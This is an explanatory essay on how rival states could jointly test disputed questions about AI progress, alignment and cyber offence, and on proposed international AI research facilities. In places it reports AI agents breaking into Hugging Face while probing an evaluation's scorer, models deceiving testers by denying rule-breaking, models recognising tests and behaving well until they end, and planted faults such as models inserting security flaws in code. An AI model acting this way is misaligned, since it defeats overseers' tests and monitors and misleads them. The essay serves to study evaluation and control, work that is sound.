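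Anthropic's own model produced these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and other internal documents from July 2026. Claude analyzed how staff and AI did them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The two models may share blind spots, and a rival would have no reason to trust either. In a joint version, raters from each side would score the same tasks.

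The index also measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster the work goes. If AI's 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, assuming the index reflects working time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic, where Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

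### A contest with fixed budgets

A and B could measure the uncertain link directly. Suppose they recruit 48 teams and give each six months to reduce the compute needed to train a language model to an agreed score. They randomly assign the teams to six groups of eight, which differ in AI access (none, an older model, or a newer model that scores 8 ECI points higher) and in compute budget (small or ten times as large).

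The budget has to cover the AI assistants as well as the experiments. Otherwise the assisted teams would receive extra compute, and B could attribute their success to that.

At the end, scorers retrain each team's model from its written recipe and test it on tasks the team has never seen. They count progress in doublings of efficiency, so a team that halves the required compute scores 1 and a team that cuts it to an eighth scores 3.

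Before the start, A and B agree on how to read the results. Suppose they accept the 15% threshold and assume that progress speeds up in proportion to research effort. To meet the threshold, the newer model would have to multiply the rate of progress by 1.15 to the power of 8, or about 3. A gain of 9% per point would only double the rate. On the small budget, a ratio above 3 therefore supports A, a ratio below 2 supports B, and anything in between leaves the question open. If the newer model tripled progress on the large budget but hardly helped on the small one, that would also support B, because a lack of compute would be limiting the research.

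The teams without AI provide a baseline for testing whether AI assistance helps at all. This baseline is less informative than it once would have been, because staff at leading companies now work with AI.

The parties also need a stopping rule. If they compared the groups five times and stopped at the first statistically significant difference, they would find a spurious one about 14% of the time, even if each comparison alone would do so only 5% of the time. A and B can watch the teams work throughout, but nobody should compare the groups until the six months are over. For safety, however, the experiment ends at once if an AI agent acts outside the test or any team's progress exceeds an agreed speed.

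Forty-eight teams, with eight in each group, would probably be too few. If skill and luck commonly make one team twice or half as fast as the average, a true ratio of 3 could be measured as anything from about 1.5 to 6. With 50 teams in each group, the range would narrow to roughly 2.3 to 4, but the experiment would need 300 teams.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which a company would randomly assign labour and compute to teams, but they acknowledge that it would be expensive. Using AI systems in place of human researchers would make hundreds of teams affordable but would reveal less about how people and AI work together. Another cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Rivals should be wary of the answers, because calibrated responses to such surveys are hard to get, as METR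 notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its own research.

### Would the result hold for later systems?

Even a clear result would apply only to the models and budgets used in the contest, but A and B care about systems that do not exist yet.

Scale is one reason for caution about what a joint experiment could show. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in early training has grown about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold at the frontier. Some improvements seem to help only in large training runs. As an extreme case, they consider a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If compute is 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further has no effect until compute grows. A short contest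 might show the doubling but end before reaching the limit. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, and they might look for different ones if it stopped growing.

Early gains can also be misleading. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 units, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's cost by a factor of ten reduces the total from 100 to 55, but no further work on it can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) similarly compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, in response to the common observation that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

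A negative result could become outdated just as easily. Cunningham and colleagues think that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If these gains keep growing, a finding that AI research does not accelerate itself may hold for only one generation of models.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) suggests a stricter criterion, under which a process is recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next. To meet this criterion, A and B would have to run several rounds, using the model from each round to help the teams in the next. Several rounds would give better evidence than a single contest, but A and B would be deliberately building the process that A fears.

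A safer check uses models that already exist. A and B could run the contest with three older models, predict from the results how much a fourth, stronger model would help, and test the prediction. If the prediction was wrong, neither state should trust a forecast for models two generations ahead. If it was right, they would know that the trend had held once, which is still only weak evidence about whether a sudden change will come.

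### Do alignment methods work on stronger models?

Alignment methods are meant to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers can test these methods only on existing models, so they have to guess whether the same methods will control later ones. A state that expects them to work might continue to develop stronger models, while a state that doubts it would want to wait for better methods.

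A joint test could use planted faults. Examiners would take a series of increasingly capable models and train half of them to misbehave in a particular way, such as slipping security flaws into the code they write. Overseers who do not know which models have the fault would then use the method being tested to try to identify them. Guessing would be right half the time, so a success rate near 50% would mean the method has failed.

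The overseers would probably use AI systems too, so the examiners should vary the capability gap between the overseeing model and the one it checks. If the success rate stayed near 95% as both models improved and the gap stayed the same, the pessimist would have some reason to think that each generation could oversee the next. If the rate fell to 60%, the optimist would have to explain why the next generation would be any easier to oversee.

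Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to understand fully what AI systems produce, which gives the pessimist some support. Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret because they cover only what its monitors caught. Raj reports that an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the agent decisions that the company analysed from August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human. A test with planted faults would show what the monitors miss.

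Even a method that lets no failure through in 1,000 independent trials could have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August alone, and a 0.3% failure rate across that many decisions would mean more than three million failures.

A strong model might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The better it is at this, the more reassuring its results look. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. A method's failure on the test is therefore more convincing than its success, so the pessimist risks less by agreeing to the test than the optimist does.

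### Does AI favour attack or defence in cyberspace?

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in and help defenders repair the flaws first. A state will want to restrict such models if it thinks AI favours attackers, but will want their use to spread quickly if it thinks AI favours defenders.

Suppose a network has 20 flaws. For each flaw, attackers find it with probability a, and defenders independently repair it in time with probability d. The attackers get in if they find even one unrepaired flaw, which happens with probability

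1 − (1 − a(1 − d))²⁰.

If a is 0.1 and d is 0.5, the attackers succeed 64% of the time. Suppose AI doubles a to 0.2. If it also raises d to 0.9, their success rate falls to 33%. If it raises d only to 0.7, their success rate rises to 71%, even though the defenders have improved. In this model, AI favours defence only if it reduces the share of flaws left unrepaired by a larger factor than it increases the attackers' chance of finding one.

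The parties could test whether AI helps attackers more than defenders by using copies of real networks, disconnected from the originals. They would compare break-ins when neither side has AI, when only one side has it, and when both do. If attackers succeeded more often with AI on both sides than with none, the state that favours rapid release would have to reconsider. Fewer break-ins would weaken the case for restrictions. The parties could also give defenders the model some weeks before attackers to find out how long a head start defenders need, which would help governments decide how to stage a release.

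A laboratory experiment can measure how well AI finds and repairs flaws, but not how soon a small hospital would install the repair. Attackers in the experiment are also given a single target, whereas real attackers can look for the weakest one. To predict the effect on a whole country, the parties would have to combine the results with data on how quickly its organisations update their systems.

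The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can attack a real company. It is little evidence of whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because one successful break-in doesn't show how many attempts defenders stop, or how well Hugging Face would have done with equally capable AI defending it.

### Tests that cause the harm they measure

The Hugging Face break-in began as a test of what OpenAI's agents could do. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. So the test gave them a motive for the attack as well as the opportunity. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training of its models after discovering what the agents had done.

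To learn whether a model can do something dangerous, examiners have to let it try, so containment is most likely to fail when the model has that ability. The research contest carries a similar risk because, if A is right, the winning teams will finish with methods for building stronger AI more cheaply. The alignment test requires examiners to give capable models faults on purpose.

The parties will disagree about how much containment they need because they expect different results. B expects the contest to stall and may see elaborate containment as a waste of money. They should still build containment for the outcome A fears, since unnecessary precautions would cost B only some money. They could also start with older models, whose abilities they know better, and move to stronger ones only if containment holds.

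An accident in a joint test could be worse than one inside a single company if the agents reached a government system in one of the participating states, because that state might mistake the intrusion for an attack by its rival. But its own observers would be at the test and could report that the intrusion was an accident.

Those observers should be able to stop the test without the other side's consent. A state that expected to lose the argument could abuse this power by stopping the test just before the result became clear. To discourage that, A and B could agree that the analysis will continue after a halt and that the scorers will release whatever they have measured by then.

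## What international AI research facilities have been proposed?

To run any of these tests, A and B would need computers, models and a place where both sides could watch. Researchers and politicians have proposed several international facilities that might provide these, often under the name "CERN for AI". Whether such a facility could settle a dispute between rivals depends partly on who its members are, since a state outside it can't help design the tests or watch them. It also depends on what the facility produces, because a powerful model gives its owners an advantage over everyone else, while an answer is equally useful to every party that trusts it.

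### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

CERN's member states pool their money to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. Advocates of a CERN for AI want to pool resources similarly, but they disagree about what to use them for. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, names the computer scientist Gary Marcus among those who want an institution for safety research on a scale beyond any one company or country. Ian Hogarth, as chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, argued for a controlled and centralised environment without a profit motive. Holger Hoos, another computer scientist, described a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world.

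Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also called for a CERN for AI, meaning an institution that pools Europe's resources. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses the phrase for something larger, a single civilian project that would combine the efforts of many countries and companies and eventually become the leading developer of advanced AI. He warns that the phrase doesn't specify which countries would take part, who would make the decisions, or whether private development would continue alongside the project, and he was unsure whether to keep using it.

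The phrase "CERN for AI" covers at least four kinds of institution: shared computers for academics, a regional laboratory meant to make its members more competitive, a joint centre for safety research, and a single international developer of frontier models. Two governments could therefore both endorse a CERN for AI while one expects to publish research and the other expects its rivals to shut down their AI programmes.

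### Shared computers and European competitiveness

The more modest proposals would help researchers who lack resources. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) argued for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, in which like-minded countries would draw on one another's strengths. The institute's stated aims included promoting democratic values and reinforcing American leadership, so China would probably not have been a member.

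The European Commission's AI Factories programme gives start-ups and academic researchers access to computing power. In *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) consider the programme useful but no substitute for the institution that von der Leyen called for. They complain that it has no targeted research strategy and that its governance isn't designed for highly capable AI. It is also too small, because the rules cap computing investment in each factory at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB200 chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000.

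Petropoulos and colleagues propose an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be countries in the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members could join only the less sensitive work. The institution would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. About €25 billion of that would go to data centres, which is more than 60 times the cap on an AI Factory. Most of the initial money would come from the EU, member governments and private partners. The institution could later earn more by licensing its models and renting out spare computing power.

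Petropoulos and colleagues propose an institution that would devote at least a quarter of its resources to basic research, such as how models arrive at their outputs and whether mathematics can guarantee limits on their behaviour. This research could answer questions that matter to the United States and China, such as whether alignment methods work on stronger models. But neither country would be a member, and Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to strengthen Europe's economy and security from its first day. They consider it dangerous to transfer sensitive technology to geopolitical competitors, and a member that shared technology without permission could be expelled. The United States and China would learn only what the institution published, although they might believe a result if they could repeat the experiment themselves.

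### A frontier developer without the United States and China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led plan, proposes that countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together. It calls them "bridge powers", meaning countries that have substantial AI talent and infrastructure but could not stay at the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. Bridge powers risk falling behind without American or Chinese models, but if they buy them, they risk losing access in a dispute.

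Keeping up would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. They extrapolate from past growth and warn readers to treat the figures with caution. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, whom they cite, expects a leading run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion by 2030. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and receive licensing rights in proportion. The plan relies on European infrastructure, including five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. These would address the complaint that the AI Factories are too small, but they would not provide a research strategy.

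Recruiting researchers may be harder than the plan suggests. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who grew up in a bridge power and now work in California, and the partnership would have to persuade them to move. The partnership would also depend on chips from American companies, so the United States could hold it back.

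This facility would build a product. Its members would get guaranteed access to its models, stronger armed forces and more influence over international rules. The facility would share research findings with its members, but the United States and China would see it as another competitor.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, an extra competitor can make disaster more likely. In the earlier case with μ = 2 and an enmity of e = 1, there was no risk when two teams raced without knowing either team's capability. Adding a third team raises the risk to about 33%. The model treats the new team as equal to the others, so it probably overstates the effect of adding a partnership with a small share of the world's chips.

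A newcomer could also make the race less hostile. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggest in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that a neutral coalition with advanced AI might make it matter less if one great power fell behind another. If the third team's arrival reduced e from 1 to two-thirds, the risk in the model would return to zero. Abecassis and colleagues hope that competition for researchers would encourage other developers to act more responsibly.

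The partnership's data centres could in principle host tests between the United States and China on neutral ground. But both countries would have to let the partnership, a competitor, handle their models, and they would be less willing to do so the closer it came to the frontier.

### Laboratories that produce findings

Ho and colleagues distinguish two institutions that people tend to conflate when they speak of a "CERN for AI". One of these, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or buys advanced AI and distributes it, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk purchases for low-income countries. It could offer affordable models in languages that commercial developers neglect. Governments could also make membership a reward for accepting limits on military AI. However, an organisation that distributes powerful technology widely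 will struggle to keep it from people who would misuse it. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and the experimental fusion reactor ITER. It would bring together leading scientists and give them computing power, engineers and access to advanced models. They would study how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse, and would make their safety findings public. Ho and colleagues expect the US and UK governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, and expect that its membership would need to broaden over time for other countries to recognise the results.

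The paper also describes a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the evidence and seek agreement among experts from many countries. One reason for such a commission is that there is no widely accepted account of how AI might develop, which makes it hard for governments to prepare. But the commission would depend on others to do the research it reviews. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could draw on 14,000 scientific papers for a recent assessment, while far less has been published on the risks of advanced AI.

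Ho and colleagues call the commission and the safety project "an obvious pairing". The commission could identify the factual questions its members disagree on, and the project could run the experiments. If the United States and China both belonged from the start, the two together would come close to a standing facility for joint experiments. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, similarly argues that an international research body has the best chance of identifying AI's risks and benefits, and that research should come before regulation while the technology is young.

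Even a well-funded laboratory of this kind could lack models to study. Companies have good reason to refuse access, because a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues note that some research needs less access. Scientists can develop many evaluations by sending a model questions and recording its answers. Studying its internal workings requires the weights, but may not require those of the latest model. The contest between research teams described earlier would require little more than the ability to query an AI assistant, but testing whether a company's newest model speeds up the company's own research would require far more access.

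Chatham House adds that a laboratory without its own frontier models would depend on companies to share their findings, and would often learn of problems late. The laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed. Ho and colleagues suggest that some researchers could hold posts at both the laboratory and a company, which might reassure that company but would worry a rival that fears spillover.

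*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, pays particular attention to containment. It compares a joint laboratory with a national "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and looks for lessons in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. It also considers how the joint laboratory could protect proprietary information and what it should do if it discovered a threat to global security. The biosafety model suits an experiment in which examiners deliberately train a model to misbehave. It is less helpful with spillover, because a scientist at a joint AI laboratory might gain a great deal by taking home a rival's training method, an incentive that biosafety staff don't have with pathogens.

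### A single developer for the world

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, another CIGI proposal, would give a joint laboratory a legally binding role. States would leave low-risk AI alone and license higher-risk AI under common standards. Developers could build and run very high-risk AI only inside the joint laboratory, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. States would have to agree on how dangerous a given system is to apply these rules. A and B might well disagree about that too, so the laboratory would need to settle factual disputes as well as house dangerous models.

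In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that one facility carry out all advanced AI development. The United States and China could champion it together, and every other country could join. Members would support it collectively and share its benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries. Elsewhere, a moratorium would prohibit training runs above a set computing limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations. Cloud computing companies would enforce the limit, and member states would verify one another's compliance.

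A fixed limit on computing power would soon become too loose. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then after three years a training run just below the limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing power when the limit was set. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time.

MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If it succeeded, it would move on to slightly more capable models. If not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) sets out the same idea and adds that the consortium could work without the pressure of a race, because a global cap on computing power would limit everyone else.

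Each step in this programme would test whether safety methods work on stronger models, and both rivals would take part. But they would have to give up their own frontier programmes before they saw any results. A treaty creating MAGIC would be a settlement, and X and Y could not reach any settlement while their forecasts of takeoff were so far apart. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

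MAGIC's security rules would also make its results harder to trust. The facility would have no internet connection and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing classified information. Reviewers would vet research before sharing it, even with other researchers from member countries. These precautions would limit spillover, but a government whose scientists saw only one compartment could not observe the whole experiment.

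Brundage would approach a single project in stages. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would first design secure chips and data centres, then work on safety and agree on a plan, and only then build AI far beyond human ability. A state could take part in the first two stages without committing to the third, and those two include most of what a joint experiment needs. Brundage suggests trying a system where participants know only some of the project's technical secrets, but he fears that too much of this secrecy could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. If the US government were closely involved, its National Security Agency might regularly test the project's defences. He acknowledges that such involvement could make the project appear to be controlled by the American security services, and China would surely see it that way.

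Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) accepts American dominance of the project in order to secure American participation. It models the project on Intelsat, which several governments created to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States and eight allies: the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that stopped their own frontier training without joining would receive some equity, limited access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

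Forethought's proposal contains real checks on the United States. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the finished model unless six of the nine founders agreed. China would have neither power. It could join later by buying equity, but the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, so they could make these decisions without China too. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, but concedes that China would be less likely to join this project than one led by the United Nations, and that its absence could lead to racing or conflict.

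Forethought also thinks that the United States is more likely to join if its leaders come to see an intelligence explosion as a real possibility. A and B disagree about that possibility. A joint experiment might therefore have to come before a project of this kind, though evidence of an approaching explosion could equally tempt the leading state to continue alone.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also considers a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It is one of four institutions that controls on computing power could support, along with national regulation and international bodies modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These controls could assure outsiders that nobody was conducting secret training runs, but the partnership would still belong to the US and its allies.

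### How the designs compare

| Proposal | First members | US and China both inside? | Main output | Likely effect on a dispute between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues: CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | No | Models and research | Adds a European competitor, though published findings might help |
| Abecassis and colleagues: multinational partnership | Bridge powers | No | Frontier models | Adds a competitor |
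| Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Possibly | Access to models | Might lower the stakes, but leaves the question open |
| Ho and colleagues: AI Safety Project | Probably the US, the UK, companies and civil society | Not at first | Safety findings | Could resolve it if China helped to design the tests |
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Possibly the US and China with supporting countries | Yes, if both agree | Safe models | Could resolve it, but only after they settle |
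| Brundage: single civilian project | A small group of countries and companies | Possibly, over time | Very advanced AI | Early stages could help if both took part |
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies | No, but China could join | AGI | Strengthens one side unless China accepts a minority role |

None of these proposed facilities would both include the two rivals from the start and limit itself to answering research questions. The AI Safety Project would need the least change to do so, because it requires no moratorium and its main output is already knowledge. China would have to be a founding member with an equal say over the tests, and the first tests could use small or older models.

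Early experiments of this kind would need far less money than the European plan. If the research contest had 300 teams, half with a computing budget of $10,000 each, as in METR's experiment, and half with ten times as much, the computing would cost $16.5 million, excluding the researchers' pay. If the parties instead needed to train a frontier model, a single run in 2028 would cost $6.6 billion, based on Abecassis and colleagues' projection. The run would also produce a valuable model, and the parties would have to decide who could use it.

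## What have joint evaluations of AI systems achieved so far?

Governments and companies have already tested AI models together without building a shared laboratory. Most of the participants were friendly governments that wanted to learn how to test AI properly. Two rival companies have also tested each other's models, and the United States and China have said they expect to discuss how they test their own models. These efforts show what the practical work of a joint experiment involves, though none has settled a dispute about AI's future.

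### Tests among friendly governments

In November 2024, the US government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

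The Network held its first joint testing exercise that month and two more in February and July 2025. The February exercise tested whether AI models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, and the participants also wanted to make testing more consistent. Every member except the United States, which had founded the Network, took part in both 2025 exercises.

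The July exercise, the largest of the three, tested AI agents, which plan, use software tools and carry out tasks. *International joint testing exercise*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it in detail. Singapore led one half, which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. It used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Each pair had one open-weight model, which anyone can download, and one closed model.

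France and Kenya wrote new tasks and tools for the joint evaluation, while Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's scoring of the English results. Six countries translated the material into their own languages and had people review the judges' decisions. Translating the material was harder than translating a conversation, because the testers also had to decide which parts of each tool, such as its name, to translate.

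The agents did poorly, behaving safely in about 40% of cases in English. That was slightly better than in other languages overall, though worse in some categories. In their best languages, one agent behaved safely in about 57% of cases and the other in about 35%. Even for the most favourable combinations of model and risk, the rate was only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversation.

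That comparison bears on whether safety training will still work as AI moves from talking to acting. But the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, and UK AISI treats the contrast as only an indication. A better test would give the same models the same dangerous requests twice, once in conversation and once with tools that let them act.

### How far the method affects the score

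UK AISI says the July exercise was mainly about method. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, likewise describes its main aim as improving testing rather than ranking models. Earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly change a result.

The judges were one source of error. One disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages they were too lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Suppose human reviewers consider an agent's behaviour safe in 40 of 100 cases. A judge that disagreed with them in 23 cases, always in the agent's favour, would rate the behaviour safe in 63.

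Errors in both directions would distort comparisons between models. Suppose one model behaves safely 60% of the time and another 40%, and a judge gets a random quarter of cases wrong. The judge would report 55% and 45%, so the reported difference would be half the true one.

The UK led the other half of the exercise, which examined hacking ability. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU gave two open-source models tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. The teams began with the same settings, allowing ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per attempt. Each team then varied different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea did not run these tests but helped to analyse the transcripts.

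Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One model became less accurate as testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while the other hardly changed. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but a fault makes failure more likely. If an agent failed 60 of 100 tasks, faults would have affected 8 to 24 of them, so its score of 40 might have been as high as 64 without the faults.

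A and B would care about the direction of an error as much as its size. Faulty tools and tight token limits make AI look less capable than it is, so they would favour B, which expects progress to stall. Lenient judges make AI look safer than it is, so they would favour whichever state is more optimistic about alignment. The Network's members could treat these errors as lessons because none of them had much to gain from a particular score.

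### From joint tests to written guidance

In December 2025, CAISI hosted the Network's members and industry representatives in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. The Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. By then it had changed its name and shifted its focus to the science of measurement.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The network's new name no longer mentions safety, and the guide is for independent evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI.

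Some of its advice would suit a joint experiment between rivals. Evaluators should state exactly what they want to measure before they begin, and should check automated scores against human judgement on a sample of answers. They should always score models by the same criteria, but may need to use different prompts and settings for each model if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best. In the July 2025 exercise, for example, a high temperature would have disadvantaged one model and barely affected the other.

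But the guide leaves out most of what A and B would need. It does not cover agents, which a realistic test of cyber attack and defence requires. It also omits studies of how much AI helps people with a task, such as the contest between research teams, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, which bear on the planted-fault test. Finally, it excludes the interpretation of results, where A and B are most likely to disagree.

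UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports from a meeting in Seoul that the Network intends to cover agents next. Members have also published papers on related problems. France's evaluation institute recommends deciding at the start who will use a result, for which decision, and what findings would change that decision. Rivals would need to do the same before a joint experiment. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method, except details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

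China can read the published guidance but has no say in writing it. According to NIST, CAISI takes part in the Network partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China therefore seems unlikely to join soon, and Chinese officials have a reason to distrust a result that only the Network has endorsed.

### Tests between rival companies

OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, yet they tested each other's models in 2025. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's models were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

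These findings embarrassed both companies, which makes them easier to believe than findings that faulted only a rival. But they concern how existing models behave, and neither company had to change its forecast of AI's future because of them.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a more formal, legally binding agreement, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model. The proposed terms excluded unreleased models and committed both companies not to keep data from the tests.

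Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint described the negotiations in September 2026 as continuing, and Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the details could still change. But The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, placed the near-agreement in the recent past. Relying on a podcast's summary of the news, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

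Ehsan suggests two reasons why such deals are hard to make. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A tester that can send a model many questions could collect those answers, and it may be hard to check that the tester has kept no data. The other is legal liability, because if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it of a danger, the warning could be used against it in court. A company can avoid this by refusing to take part, so Ehsan expects cross-testing to last only if a rule requires everyone to do it.

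Nobody has confirmed that either problem ended the talks. An experiment on a trajectory question might create less liability than a safety test, because finding that AI research accelerates itself would not show that any product is defective. But the danger from spillover would be greater, because the experiment would need the companies' newest models and internal methods, both of which the proposed agreement left out.

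Companies have offered much deeper access to evaluators that don't compete with them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Depending on the assessment, the four firms may see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Apollo will examine whether selected models, some unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

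An outside evaluator could therefore investigate questions that a rival could not. But OpenAI's rivals will have to rely on what the evaluators publish, which companies have also tried to control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time, which would also make it harder for the same team to compare the two.

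Both companies dispute part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

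Rival AI companies may eventually agree on common tests. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by the three companies to create a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Common standards would make the companies' separate test results easier to compare, even if they never tested a model together.

### The United States and China

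The American and Chinese governments first met officially to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the meeting produced no joint statement or concrete decisions. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

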